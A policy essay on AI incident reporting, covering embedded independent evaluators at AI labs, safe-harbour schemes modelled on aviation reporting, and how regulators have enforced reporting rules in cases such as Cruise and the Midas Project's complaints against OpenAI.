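Someone who works in a developer's offices can hear about a problem as it happens, while an annual audit covers past records. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

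OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators with broad access might well have connected the warning signs that OpenAI's own teams failed to connect before the Hugging Face breach. The arrangement also costs regulators nothing. But the comparison with bank examiners is too favorable, because examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. An AI company that disliked its evaluators' conclusions could let a voluntary agreement lapse.

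Redactions can also hide important evidence. In a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding it from the public, but not from a regulator with secure systems.

To help detect unreported incidents, embedded evaluators would need a right or duty to tell the authorities about any incident they thought the company should have reported. Companies might then show the evaluators less. A law could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the evaluators access to incident records and by giving the company a limited time, perhaps three days, to comment before the evaluators contact the regulator.

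### Safe harbours

A safe harbour goes further than a discount by promising little or no penalty to those who report promptly and honestly. The best-known example is NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme. A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can send NASA a form within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name and returns a dated slip as proof of filing.

NASA doesn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who made the mistake. If the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. Because the protection only helps pilots who are caught, it is worth more to them when they think the FAA is likely to notice.

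The scheme would need changes to suit AI. It protects individual pilots, of whom there are hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report would often identify the developer even without a name. The FAA also has a programme for companies, which is a closer precedent. Under it, an airline that promptly discloses an accidental violation, stops it and fixes the cause can avoid a fine.

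That programme also provides the best evidence for the main objection to safe harbours, that they excuse negligence. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor allowed it to, treating the disclosure as if it settled the matter. After two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

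The case supports putting strict conditions on safe harbours more than it supports abandoning them. A company should lose its protection if it knowingly continues the dangerous activity, leaves out important facts or repeats a fault it promised to fix. Someone other than the official who handles the disclosure should check the repair. Victims should still be free to claim compensation, since they never agreed to give up their rights in exchange for better safety data.

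GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. In the US states, a useful pilot could waive the fine for a framework violation that a company disclosed within 72 hours. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, though they could still prove the underlying facts in other ways. The waiver would save a company at most $1 million in California and $3 million in New York or Illinois. That would not persuade many large companies, so the protection in lawsuits would probably matter more. A pilot with an end date would let legislators see whether reports increased before they made the protections permanent.

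### What authorities have punished so far

The robotaxi company Cruise provides the clearest case of a penalty for an incomplete report about an automated system. Its reports on an October 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. It also paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator.

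These payments came to about $2.1 million, but the other consequences were far greater. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, which supports letting authorities share reports. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though high costs and competition also contributed to that decision.

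Penalties are smaller and slower when the agency that receives reports can't impose them. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents, and a 2020 rule requires companies to report serious accidental releases to it within eight hours. The board relies on the Environmental Protection Agency to enforce the rule, and in 2024 the two agencies signed an agreement on working together. In the first case they resolved, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric paid a penalty equal to about one minute of its revenue. It paid $45,273 for failing to report a serious injury from a gas leak in June 2023, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces ‘first-ever enforcement action’ on reporting rule*.

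Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue. The act requires the office only to "consider" passing reports on. The office and the Attorney General should agree before January 2027 on when a late or missing report goes to the Attorney General's lawyers.

A regulator that mostly waits for complaints can miss potential violations, as happened in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed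 the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line did not reach the right department.

Applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so the small number of complaints did not show that employers were complying. Victims of AI incidents may be just as unaware that AI was involved. The hiring law also lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no published audit can't easily tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Outsiders face the same difficulty when a developer decides that an incident was not reportable.

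The most prominent accusations under California's law come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own policy required. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but did not announce a case.

The group published another analysis in September, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In its framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had released several major models since May without publishing these tiers. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that a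 separate internal framework remained the foundation of its safety work. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI does not assess loss of control under the internal framework.

None of these accusations concerns an unreported incident. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its publications because both were public. Outside groups cannot make a similar comparison when an incident leaves no public trace, so they will probably continue to find missing documents more often than missing incident reports.

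By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident under their new laws. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General is still investigating the Hugging Face breach, but a reporting penalty looks unlikely because the state's emergency office has said OpenAI did not have to report it.
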